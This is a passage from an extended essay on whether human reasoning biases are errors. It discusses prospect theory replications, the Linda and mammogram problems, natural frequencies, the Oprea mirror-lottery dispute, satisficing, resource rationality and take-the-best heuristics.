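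Researchers who combined the evidence have reached different estimates. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average ratio of 1.96. Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett reanalysed data from a smaller set of experiments with gambles and found a ratio of 1.31. If we ignore the slight curve in the value of money, someone with the higher ratio will risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if she could win at least $196, while someone with the lower ratio needs only $131.

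David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that psychologists had attributed effects to loss aversion that have other causes. For example, people often refuse to trade something they own for something equally good. They may dislike losing it, or they may just see no reason to trade. Ruggeri's replication of the 1979 questions can't settle this, since it didn't test such explanations against each other.

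### How much people differ

A finding that is reliable for a group may not describe everyone in it. In the "saved" version of the Asian disease problem, 28% of students took the gamble, and nearly a quarter of the money managers took the safer bet in the second pair. Philip Millroth and colleagues tested each of their subjects for nine of the supposedly irrational patterns of prospect theory. No one showed all nine, and the most common number was two. Three-quarters of these subjects were poor with numbers. Ruggeri's subjects, who were mostly university-educated, typically showed five of the patterns his team tested.

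In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the whole fourfold pattern of seeking and avoiding risk, but to very different degrees. One exception took the risk in only 16% of the choices that involved small chances of winning and in 80% of those that involved small chances of losing, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Students' attitudes to gains predicted almost nothing about their attitudes to comparable losses, so there was no sign that some were generally bold and others generally cautious. Individual students were also not very consistent. The correlation between the prices they gave the same gamble on different days was only 0.55.

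Prospect theory's formulas allow each person to have her own curves for value and probability. *Replications will not help*, a reply to Ruggeri's study, is therefore too harsh in arguing that the theory fails because it can't account for individual differences. But researchers have to estimate a person's curves from her past choices, which are noisy. Someone who used the median numbers from 1992 to predict what a particular student would pay for a long-shot bet could easily be wrong about whether she would pay too much or too little.

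## Are the departures errors by the subjects or by the experimenters?

Psychologists who report a bias assume that their norm applies to the problem, that the subjects understood the problem as the psychologists did, and that the answers show how the subjects reason. Critics have denied each of these assumptions. Most students in the Linda experiment judged a feminist bank teller more probable than a bank teller, and someone who wanted to defend them could say any of the following:

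- The norm is wrong or doesn't apply. Perhaps probability theory has no bearing on what one particular woman does for a living.
- The students answered a different question. They may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case they were right.
- The answer was a slip. The students know that a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts, but they failed to use this knowledge.

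These defences need different evidence. If people misunderstood the question, clearer wording should remove the error. If they slipped, they should correct themselves when they have more time or a reason to concentrate. But neither result would show whether the norm is right. To judge that, we need an account of what makes a norm of reasoning correct.

### Cohen's argument from intuition

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be incompetent reasoners. His reason was that we can justify a rule of reasoning only by appealing to intuitions, meaning our untutored inclinations to judge particular inferences right or wrong. On his account, a logician looks for the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions and accepts a few exceptions, as physicists accept small deviations from the ideal gas laws.

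Suppose a psychologist wants to describe people's competence, meaning their underlying ability to reason, as opposed to how they reason when tired or distracted. According to Stich, Cohen held that she must start with the same intuitions as the logician and idealise them in the same way, so she will arrive at the same rules. On this view, if she seemed to find that people had a different competence, that would only be evidence that the logician's norm needed revising.

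Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He compared them to slips of the tongue, from which a linguist can learn something about memory and attention but can't conclude that the speaker doesn't know her own language. He thought the selection task produced a genuine illusion, like a visual one, and that some statistics problems only tested whether people had studied the subject.

Stich's objection starts from the same comparison to language. A Korean and a Frenchman have different linguistic competences, and nobody asks which is correct. Whether people also differ in how they reason is an empirical question, and Stich thought the experiments made it very likely that they do. If so, Cohen's method yields several sets of norms. Cohen could say that each set is right for the people who have it, or that the majority's is right for everyone, but either answer could make a plainly bad inference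 correct.

Stich's example is regression to the mean. A student who gets the best mark in the class on one test will probably do somewhat worse on the next, because her first result was probably partly luck. Most people seem to ignore this when they make predictions, and many find it counterintuitive even after someone explains it. If majority intuition determined the norm, they would be right to ignore it.

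In 1980, Stich and Richard Nisbett had made a similar point with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of reds on a fair roulette wheel, black is more likely than usual. Some people accept this as a general rule, not just in the heat of a game. Stich and Nisbett found it in a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who taught that the longer one face of a die fails to appear, the closer its appearance comes to certainty.

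Cohen could reply that Coppée must also have had the intuition that a die's earlier throws don't affect the next one, and that he would have dropped the rule if he had noticed the conflict. That may be true of Coppée, but it is a prediction about what people would accept after more thought. The prediction could be false, so Cohen could no longer rule out incompetence without looking at the evidence.

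Stich and Nisbett proposed that when we criticise an inference, we compare it with the rules that experts in that kind of reasoning accept on reflection. This fits psychologists' practice of marking answers by the rules of statistics. It also allows for people to improve by learning to reason as the experts do. The proposal works less well where experts disagree. When Allais first showed Savage two choices between lotteries, Savage chose as most people do and violated his own axiom. Savage later decided that he had made a mistake, but Allais, who was just as expert, saw nothing wrong with the choices and thought the axiom was wrong.

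### Single events and natural frequencies

Statisticians also disagree about what a probability is, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used this disagreement against Kahneman and Tversky in the early 1990s. On the frequentist view, a probability is the proportion of cases in a long series in which something happens. A frequentist can therefore ask what proportion of women like Linda are bank tellers, but can't assign a probability to Linda herself being one. Gigerenzer argued that on this view people who rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" for Linda haven't violated probability theory, because the theory doesn't cover judgments about a single person.

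Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that we don't need a number to see that some judgments about single events are wrong. A patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not it makes sense to put a figure on his chances, and most people would call it an error to deny this. The same reply works for Linda, who can't be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. Gigerenzer's objection has more force when a problem demands an exact figure, because the figure depends on which group we compare the person with. For example, a woman who sees her doctor about a lump is more likely to have cancer than the average woman of her age.

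Gigerenzer also had a practical proposal, which was to state the information as counts of people instead of percentages. Suppose that 1% of women who go for breast screening have cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. One of the women tests positive. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

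P(cancer, if positive) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Many people who see the problem in percentages, including doctors, give an answer of 70% or more. Here is the same information in what Gigerenzer called natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women who go for screening, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer:

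8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

The second calculation is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 of the women have cancer, so we can work out the answer from the 8 and the 95 without using the 1%. Counts lose this advantage if someone rescales them, for example by saying that 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive and so do about 10 of every 100 without it.

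In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned as Bayes's rule requires in 16% of cases when they saw percentages and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs confirmed that natural frequencies help but found lower rates, 4% and 24% respectively. About three-quarters of people therefore still get such problems wrong with natural frequencies.

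Gigerenzer explained the improvement by saying that human minds evolved to deal with counts of events. Kahneman and Tversky gave a simpler explanation, that counts make it easier to see how one group is contained in another. They pointed out that they had reported the effect in 1983. When they asked for percentages in a survey of men's health, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men who had suffered one at any age. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake.

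Their main empirical reply was that people also misjudge frequencies. In another of their experiments, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and a different group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. The first was higher because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, but every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second category can't contain fewer words.

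Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, later tested frequency versions of the Linda problem together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In their 2001 article, the error appeared with some wordings but not others, and the two sides still disagreed about why.

Experiments with natural frequencies show that people can reason better than their answers to percentage problems suggest, which supports Cohen's distinction between competence and performance. They don't show that the norm is wrong, since the right answer about the mammogram is 7.8% in both formats, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used Bayes's rule to decide which students answered correctly. A doctor who reads the percentages in a leaflet and tells a patient she probably has cancer has still made a serious error, even if a better leaflet would have prevented it.

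### The selection task as a search for information

In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the subjects of the selection task by judging their answers by a different standard. Psychologists had used the rules of logic, but Oaksford and Chater suggested that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger population and look for those likely to give the most information about whether the rule holds in general.

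A simplified version of their calculation shows how this can change the answer. The rule is that any card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. Suppose 10% of cards have a circle on the left, 20% have one on the right, and someone thinks it equally likely that the rule is true and that the two sides are unrelated.

If she unmasks a card with a circle on the right, she will find one on the left half the time if the rule is true, but only 10% of the time if the sides are unrelated. Finding a circle raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 83%, and finding none lowers it to 36%. If she instead unmasks a card with no circle on the right, a circle on the left would refute the rule, but there is only a 10% chance of one even if the sides are unrelated. She will most likely find none, which raises the probability of the rule only from 50% to 53%.

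The table shows how much she would learn from each card on average, in bits, where one bit would settle the question. The last column shows how often people chose the corresponding card in 34 experiments that Oaksford and Chater compiled.

| Visible half of the card | Expected information | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Circle on the left | 0.61 bits | 89% |
| Circle on the right | 0.15 bits | 62% |
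| No circle on the right | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| No circle on the left | 0.01 bits | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns. It depends on circles being rare, which Oaksford and Chater thought a sensible default because most properties we mention in rules are rare. If most cards had circles on both sides, the card with no circle on the right would be more informative than the one with a circle there.

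This is a good explanation of why so many people choose the card that logic says is useless. It doesn't show that they answered the question correctly, since the instructions in the version Stich describes asked about "these cards", not a population. Subjects who treated the four cards as a sample were answering a different question. The model also doesn't explain why some people, after seeing a card break the rule, still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. Oaksford and Chater found that telling people how common each symbol is shifted their choices as predicted, but Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues didn't.

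### Do abler people follow the norm more often?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for a way to decide between these defences without first settling what the right norm is. In a series of studies from the late 1990s, they compared students' answers to the standard problems with their scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test. They reasoned that if the experimenters were using the wrong norm, students with higher scores should be no more likely to follow it, and might even be less likely to.

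The more able students followed the norm more often on many problems. In one sample, the 121 students who made the error about Linda had scored 82 points lower on average than the 29 who avoided it. Students who solved the selection task when it used abstract symbols also had higher scores. Students who did badly on one problem tended to do badly on others, which wouldn't happen if the errors were just random lapses of attention.

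On some problems that require people to combine a base rate with other evidence, however, as in the mammogram example, the more able students were no closer to the standard answer. In 2008, Stanovich and West reported that ability made little or no difference to framing, anchoring and several other biases. In many of these experiments, each person saw only one version of a problem. Ability seems to help people avoid contradicting themselves when they see both versions, but not to notice that they would have answered the other version differently.

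Even where abler people follow a norm more often, this is weak evidence that the norm is right. Able students may have studied statistics, or be better at guessing what a psychologist wants to hear. *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019) found that choices that conflict with expected utility theory are more common among people who are better with numbers. If abler people were always right, this would count against expected utility theory as a norm.

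But people who are bad with numbers may choose more erratically, which would hide any pattern in their preferences. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, favours the view that lower ability leads to more errors, not to a different attitude to risk. It also notes that in most experiments on risk, someone who chooses at random will appear to seek risk, so an experimenter can mistake random choices for a preference.

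### Prospect theory without risk

The same problem is central to a recent dispute among economists. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns that prospect theory describes have anything to do with risk.

Oprea's subjects put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. When the set was a lottery, the computer would open one box at random and pay the subject what was inside, so she had a 90% chance of $25. When the set was what Oprea called a deterministic mirror, the computer would add up the money in all the boxes and divide by 100, so she was certain to get $22.50. Oprea measured what the set was worth to her by having her choose between it and sure sums that rose in steps of $1.

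A cautious person may reasonably accept less than $22.50 in place of the lottery, but nobody has a reason to accept less in place of the mirror, which is just a complicated description of $22.50. The 184 people in the main experiment nevertheless undervalued such mirrors, and they overvalued mirrors in which only 10 boxes held $25. With losses, they did the reverse. This whole pattern, which prospect theory attributes to probability weighting, was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

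Oprea also found something like loss aversion. Subjects considered sets in which half the boxes subtracted $10 or $15 and the other half added a larger sum. In the mirror version they would receive the average for certain, so they should have accepted any set whose gain exceeded its loss, but they required a still larger gain. This effect was about 80% as strong as in lotteries.

People who departed furthest from the average payout in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the prospect theory pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is mistakes people make because valuing a complicated option takes effort. Using four boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier changed little. The pattern weakened when he paid university students five times as much, and it weakened more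 in mirrors, where it was 82% as strong as in lotteries. Loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in lotteries.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in 2025 and blamed the result on a confusing experiment. Simonsohn explained on the blog Data Colada that the instructions included four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% of subjects got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who got them all right, the median subject valued mirrors at exactly what they paid and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

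Many subjects also gave valuations that make no sense under any theory. About 21% valued 10 boxes of $25 more highly than 90 boxes of $25, or made a similar mistake, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers. Even among subjects who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% made such mistakes.

Simonsohn showed how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Subjects who stop paying attention and pick values at random between $0 and $25 will average about $12.50, whatever the set is worth. If one subject in five does this and the rest give the correct value, the average valuation will be $4.50 for a set worth $2.50 and $20.50 for a set worth $22.50. It will look as if people had overweighted a small probability and underweighted a large one.

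Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his critics had both dropped everyone who made a mistake and switched from the mean to the median. If they had only dropped those subjects, the pattern would have survived, because the mean valuations of mirrors among the quarter of subjects who made no mistakes still departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts (p < 0.001 in every task).

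Both sides can be right about the numbers, as a made-up example shows. If 55 of 100 people value a $2.50 mirror correctly and 45 say $10, the median is $2.50 and the mean is almost $5.90. The median is correct because most people got it right, and the mean is higher because the mistakes were all too high. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of the errors in valuing mirrors ran in the direction prospect theory predicts, even among people who had made no mistakes in the instructions.

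He also denied that the questions measured confusion. He had included them to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before they could continue. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half as people worked through the questions, and only about 10% of subjects consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. In his view, mistakes early in the training mostly show who isn't making an effort. Such people had larger errors in lotteries as well as in mirrors, as he would expect if both are hard to value.

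Oprea's points about the training questions are persuasive, but the mean doesn't settle the matter, because a few careless people are enough to shift it. They will shift it toward prospect theory because of where the correct values lie on the scale. They could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, as Banki and his co-authors argue in the revised abstract that Wu circulated in July (*Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, 2025). Someone who answers at random in one part of the experiment will probably do so in the other.

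Oprea accepts much of this. He had already suggested that people might guess or drift towards the middle of the scale, and he counts these as the shortcuts his mirrors were meant to detect. So the two sides agree that careless valuation can produce the pattern, but disagree about how much it contributed to the earlier evidence for prospect theory. If nonsensical answers were seven times as common in Oprea's experiment as in earlier ones, his subjects are a poor guide to the subjects in those. Oprea has said that his critics compared his data with only a small selection of studies, and that a similar experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had few such answers and the same results.

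Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes, which is hard to reconcile with Simonsohn's 21%. But Sohn agrees with the other critics that random answers account for most of the pattern in mirrors, and that people who passed this check valued mirrors much closer to what the mirrors paid.

### Later tests

Experimenters can avoid the problem by offering people a straight choice, for instance between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers then push the results towards an even split and away from what prospect theory predicts. Wu ran an experiment of this kind with lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with lotteries when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with the corresponding mirrors. Only half of them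 took the 10% lottery, so the result doesn't fully support the theory. Vieider had earlier reported that choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

A much larger set of experiments supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) collected more than 74,000 decisions from over 4,000 people. They studied people's reluctance to take small risks and the inconsistency that appears when experimenters divide every probability in a choice by the same number. Both patterns also appeared in matching tasks without risk. But when the researchers emphasised that these tasks involved no risk, or looked only at the tasks people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the tasks without risk and remained strong in those with real risk.

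Bernheim and colleagues haven't refuted Oprea's main finding, the overvaluing of small chances, because they didn't test it. They do show that people may behave similarly with and without risk because they mistake one kind of task for the other. They also found that misunderstanding the options couldn't explain either pattern in the risky tasks. This weakens the defence that subjects were answering a different question. However, the checks behind this finding missed many plain mistakes in the tasks without risk and may have missed some in the risky ones.

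Oprea's criticism applies best to experiments in which people value gambles. Tversky and Kahneman based their 1992 formulas on such an experiment, so part of the curve they fitted may reflect answers drifting towards the middle of the scale. The criticism applies much less to the questions that Ruggeri's team repeated in 19 countries, because people chose between two options and random answers would have made the effects smaller.

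*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) argues that if better experiments did find the whole pattern in mirrors, this would support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility of this kind "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also didn't think it was peculiar to risk, since they based the theory partly on how people perceive changes in brightness, loudness and temperature. If the distortions come from general features of perception, they should also appear where there is no risk. Wakker compares Oprea's inference to denying that we are human because we share most of our genes with apes.

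Oprea replies that he was defending a long-standing interpretation of prospect theory and never meant to reject it as a description. On that interpretation, the theory describes the shortcuts people use when an option is difficult to value, rather than their considered tastes for risk. He and Wakker therefore agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Part of the confusion comes from the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for what is really better for a person by her own standards, while most economists use it for whatever she chooses. If a woman pays $5 for a guaranteed $2.50, she has made a mistake about her preferences in Oprea's sense, but has revealed an odd preference in the usual sense.

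## Can biases be the best use of a limited mind?

Oprea and his critics agree that careless people misvalue complicated options, and carelessness can be sensible. Suppose a subject would value a set of boxes at $20 without much thought and could find out in an hour that it is worth $22.50. The hour's work would gain her at most $2.50, so if her time is worth more than that, she is better off making the mistake than doing the calculation. Several research programmes explain biases as side effects of procedures that suit a mind with little time, information and computing power.

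### Satisficing

In the mid-1930s, Herbert Simon studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department agreed on what the playgrounds were for but kept quarrelling over whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising children's play. Simon's economics books implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. As Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, they couldn't, because nobody knew how to measure those effects. Instead, each manager pursued a goal he could see. One wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the other wanted a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

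*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) presented Simon's first formal model of choice under such limits. It replaced the agent who ranks every option with one who examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches her aspiration level, the lowest result that would satisfy her. Simon called this satisficing.

A man selling his house might set his aspiration level at $15,000. He would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory, but Simon argued that offers often come one after another, so the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. The aspiration level also changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so a seller who asks too much will lower his price until somebody buys.

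Simon used two middle-game chess positions to estimate how much computation a player saves by looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of the best move. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways, but with this approach he could examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each case.

How well such a simple procedure works depends on the environment. In a second paper, in 1956, Simon imagined an animal that needs only food and wanders along branching paths until it sees some. Let p be the proportion of branching points that have food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead the animal can see, and H the number of moves it can make without eating before it starves. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view, and the animal has to see food at least v moves before it would starve. Its chance of starving before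 the next meal is therefore

(1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and an animal can go 100 moves without eating. If it sees two moves ahead, it has about a 38% chance of starving. If it sees three, the chance falls to about 6 in 100,000, and the animal doesn't need a more sophisticated way to search. But if food were ten times as rare, the animal that sees three moves ahead would also have a 38% chance of starving. Simon later compared the mind's limits and the structure of the environment to the two blades of scissors, because neither explains behaviour alone.

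### When search has a cost

Satisficing can even be the best possible policy. Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and that waiting for each offer costs the seller $2,000. If we call the lowest possible offer 0 and the highest 1, each look at a new offer has a cost, c, of 0.02. When the seller has an offer of a, the next one has a probability of 1 − a of being better, and if it is better, it will be better by (1 − a)/2 on average. One more look is therefore worth (1 − a)²/2 to him. He should stop once this is no more than the cost, so the lowest offer he should accept is given by

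(1 − a)²/2 = c, or a = 1 − √(2c)

With c at 0.02, a is 0.8, so the seller should take the first offer of at least $280,000. One offer in five is that high, so he will see five offers on average. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on when to stop searching, proves that this rule is optimal, whether or not he can go back to earlier offers. The table compares the rule with other aspiration levels.

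| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Price minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| $250,000 | 2 | $275,000 | $271,000 |
| $270,000 | 3.3 | $285,000 | $278,300 |
| $280,000 | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| $290,000 | 10 | $295,000 | $275,000 |

Simon had himself derived an optimal acceptance price in the appendix to his 1955 paper, but he didn't regard satisficing as a form of optimisation. To calculate the price, a seller needs to know how likely every offer is on every future day, and people making complicated choices rarely have that kind of information. When the economist George Stigler published a theory in 1961 in which people search until another look is no longer worth it, Simon thought Stigler had put the idea "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon's seller starts with a high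 price, watches what people offer and adjusts. Simon granted that this might lead to the optimal price in the long run, but the seller never has to calculate it.

The table shows why rough adjustment may be good enough. A seller whose level is $10,000 too low loses less than $2,000 on average. The table also shows why it would be hard to tell from a seller's profits whether he had calculated the best level or come near it by trial and error.

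### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, bring optimisation back, but they apply it to the procedure for choosing instead of the choice itself. Of all the procedures that a person's brain can run, they look for the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of running the procedure

Deliberating takes time and attention that a person could have used for something else. Suppose a woman can pick the phone contract with the lowest monthly fee in a minute, which saves her $50 on average, or compare every contract in detail in an hour, which saves her $60. If her time is worth $20 an hour, she gains about $49.67 from the quick method and $40 from the detailed comparison, after subtracting the value of her time. But if she is choosing for a firm with ten phones, the savings rise to $500 and $600 while the time stays the same,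 so she should compare the contracts in detail.

Working out which procedure is best could take longer than using either. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the woman doesn't have to work it out, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most such problems for her. Stigler's theory, by contrast, seems to require people to solve them in their heads. This reply is more convincing for choices that people make often, or that our ancestors made, than for phone contracts. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfect, since evolution and learning have limits too.

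The approach can explain some behaviour that looks wasteful. Suppose one button pays out 70% of the time and another 30%. Someone who always presses the first will win 70% of the time. But people often press each button about as often as it pays, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person would behave like this if she imagined a single trial before each choice and pressed the button that won in her imagination. Imagining more trials would improve her choices but leave time for fewer of them. If she needs one second to imagine a trial and ten seconds to press a button and collect the result, imagining one trial gives her the most wins per hour. If pressing and collecting take a minute, she should imagine five. This broadly fits experiments in which people choose the better option more often when more money is at stake.

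Stronger evidence comes from a heuristic that was derived from theory before it was observed in people. Lieder and his colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best procedure, given a decision problem and the costs of thinking. They applied it to gambles whose possible payoffs stayed hidden until a person clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the program found a heuristic that nobody had described before. A person using it looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely case, and takes the first gamble that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this heuristic on the kind of problem for which it was optimal.

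### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

People in Tversky and Kahneman's study saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 before they estimated what share of United Nations members were African countries. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people started from the number they saw and adjusted it too little. On the resource-rational account, people stop adjusting when another step would no longer be worth the effort.

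Suppose a woman's knowledge would lead her to answer 25% if she thought for long enough. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and is worth the effort only if it reduces her error by more than four percentage points. If she starts from 65%, the first three adjustments reduce her error by 20, 10 and 5 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so she stops at 30%. If she starts from 10%, the first reduces her error by 7.5 points and a second would reduce it by only 3.75, so she stops at 17.5%. She knows the same facts in both cases and stops at the right time, yet her answer depends on where the wheel started her. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, the mind accepts or rejects each proposed adjustment partly at random, in a way that would eventually lead it to the answer Bayes's rule requires.

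This account implies that people will adjust further when the penalty for errors is larger and less far when the penalty for taking time is larger. If the penalty for errors doubles, the woman who starts from 65 should take a fourth step and answer 27.5%, and if the penalty for each step doubles, she should stop at 35%. In 2018, Falk Lieder and three colleagues reported two experiments that controlled what people knew and varied the penalties for time and error separately. Both predictions were correct, whether people came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

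These experiments are good evidence that people trade accuracy against time when they adjust an estimate, but weaker evidence that they do so optimally, because any theory on which thinking takes effort would predict the direction of both effects. The account also doesn't easily explain why anybody would start from a number on a wheel of fortune, when starting from her own rough guess would leave less to adjust. Perhaps 65 is the easiest starting point because she has just had to decide whether the true percentage is higher or lower. Or she may not be adjusting at all. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued in 2001 that people adjust from numbers they come up with themselves, such as 1776 when asked what year George Washington became president. Numbers from an experimenter may influence estimates mainly by bringing to mind facts that fit them.

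### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues also build on Simon's work, but they deny that a heuristic must sacrifice accuracy to save effort. Under their theory of ecological rationality, how rational a heuristic is depends on how well it achieves a person's goals in a particular environment. In the right environment, a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information.

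Their best-known example is a heuristic called take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. It helps someone judge, for instance, which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you recognise both, consider the cue with the highest validity. A cue is a feature that a city may have, such as being the national capital. Its validity is the proportion of pairs in which the city with the feature is the larger one, counting only pairs in which one city has it and the other doesn't.
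3. If only one of the two cities has the feature, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue, and guess if you run out of cues.

Suppose neither city is the capital and both host trade fairs, but only one has a football team in the top league. Take-the-best chooses the city with the team and ignores universities, railway lines and everything else that might favour the other city.

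In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight. They fitted both methods to half of each of 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and professors' salaries. On that half, regression was right in 77% of comparisons and take-the-best in 75%. On the other half, regression was right in 68% and take-the-best in 71%, although take-the-best looked at 2.4 cues on average and regression used 7.7.

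Regression lost more accuracy because some of the patterns in a small sample are accidents, and a method that adjusts a weight for every cue adjusts to the accidents too. Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here has a narrower meaning than in psychology: how far the method's average prediction over many samples would be from the truth. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is variation that no method could predict. Ignoring information usually adds bias but reduces variance.

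A café owner wants to forecast daily coffee sales. On cold days she sells 2 cups more than her overall average, and on warm days 2 fewer, but sales also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10 cups. If she ignores the weather, this adds 2² = 4 to her squared error. If she estimates the effect of the weather from n days, half of them cold, she adds 10²/n. After ten days that is 10, so ignoring the weather is better. After 25 days the two methods are equally good, and after 100 days, using the weather adds only 1.

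Investors face a similar problem. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 formal methods of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally among the assets. None of the 14 consistently did better than equal division. With 25 assets, the standard method of weighing expected returns against risk would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

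These results refute the idea that using more information always makes a decision more accurate, but they don't show that it is best to ignore information completely. After ten days, the café owner could multiply her estimate of the effect of the weather by 2/7. This would add 2.9 to her squared error, less than she would add by either ignoring the estimate or trusting it fully. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. Ordinary regression, at the other extreme, makes no such assumptions. In all their simulations, a method between the two did best. They argue that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of the environment, not because they are simple.

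Take-the-best has also remained competitive in later comparisons with methods more sophisticated than regression. It tends to do well when data are scarce or when the best cue is much more informative than the others. Gigerenzer could therefore say that Parpart's intermediate methods are better only for someone who can compute them and knows roughly how strong the assumptions should be. That is a fair defence of using the heuristic, but it reintroduces the idea that heuristics give up some accuracy to save computation.

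People don't always use take-the-best even when they could. In experiments by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks in 2003, only a third of participants followed all of its rules for searching, stopping and choosing, and many of the others gathered more information than it requires.

### Can a theorist excuse any bias?

To show that a bias is the best use of a limited mind, a theorist has to say how much effort thinking takes, which procedures the mind can run, and which environment they suit. A theorist who can choose all three after seeing the bias can excuse almost any bias. For example, the gym members overestimated how often they would go and gave up about $600 each on average. One could say that thinking about their attendance was too tiring, that they had no mental procedure for averaging past visits, or that their minds evolved where there were no gyms. Any of these might be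 true. But a member could remember in a few minutes how often she went last month, so anyone who thinks avoiding that effort was worth more than $600 to her should have evidence for it.

The theorist's choice of environment can also make the same habit seem rational or foolish. Stich's toad was following a rule that works well in a pond when it swallowed lead shot. We can use ecological rationality to judge a habit clearly in each environment, but not to decide which environment matters for a person whose ancestors hunted for food and who now has to choose a pension. Millgram used an idea similar to ecological rationality to argue against the ideal of a perfect agent.

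In the last step of Lieder and Griffiths's method, a researcher whose predictions fail revises the assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and starts again. They call this "a double-edged sword", because it can reveal real limits but can also produce a model in which irrational behaviour counts as rational. They recommend measuring people's limits independently, for instance with tests of memory or processing speed. Where that isn't possible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts findings it wasn't designed to explain. They argue that resource-rational models are falsifiable because the brain's limits are real and measurable, but they admit that measuring these limits is difficult and that researchers often have to estimate them from behaviour. Estimating one person's limits this way is harder still when her aims are also unknown.

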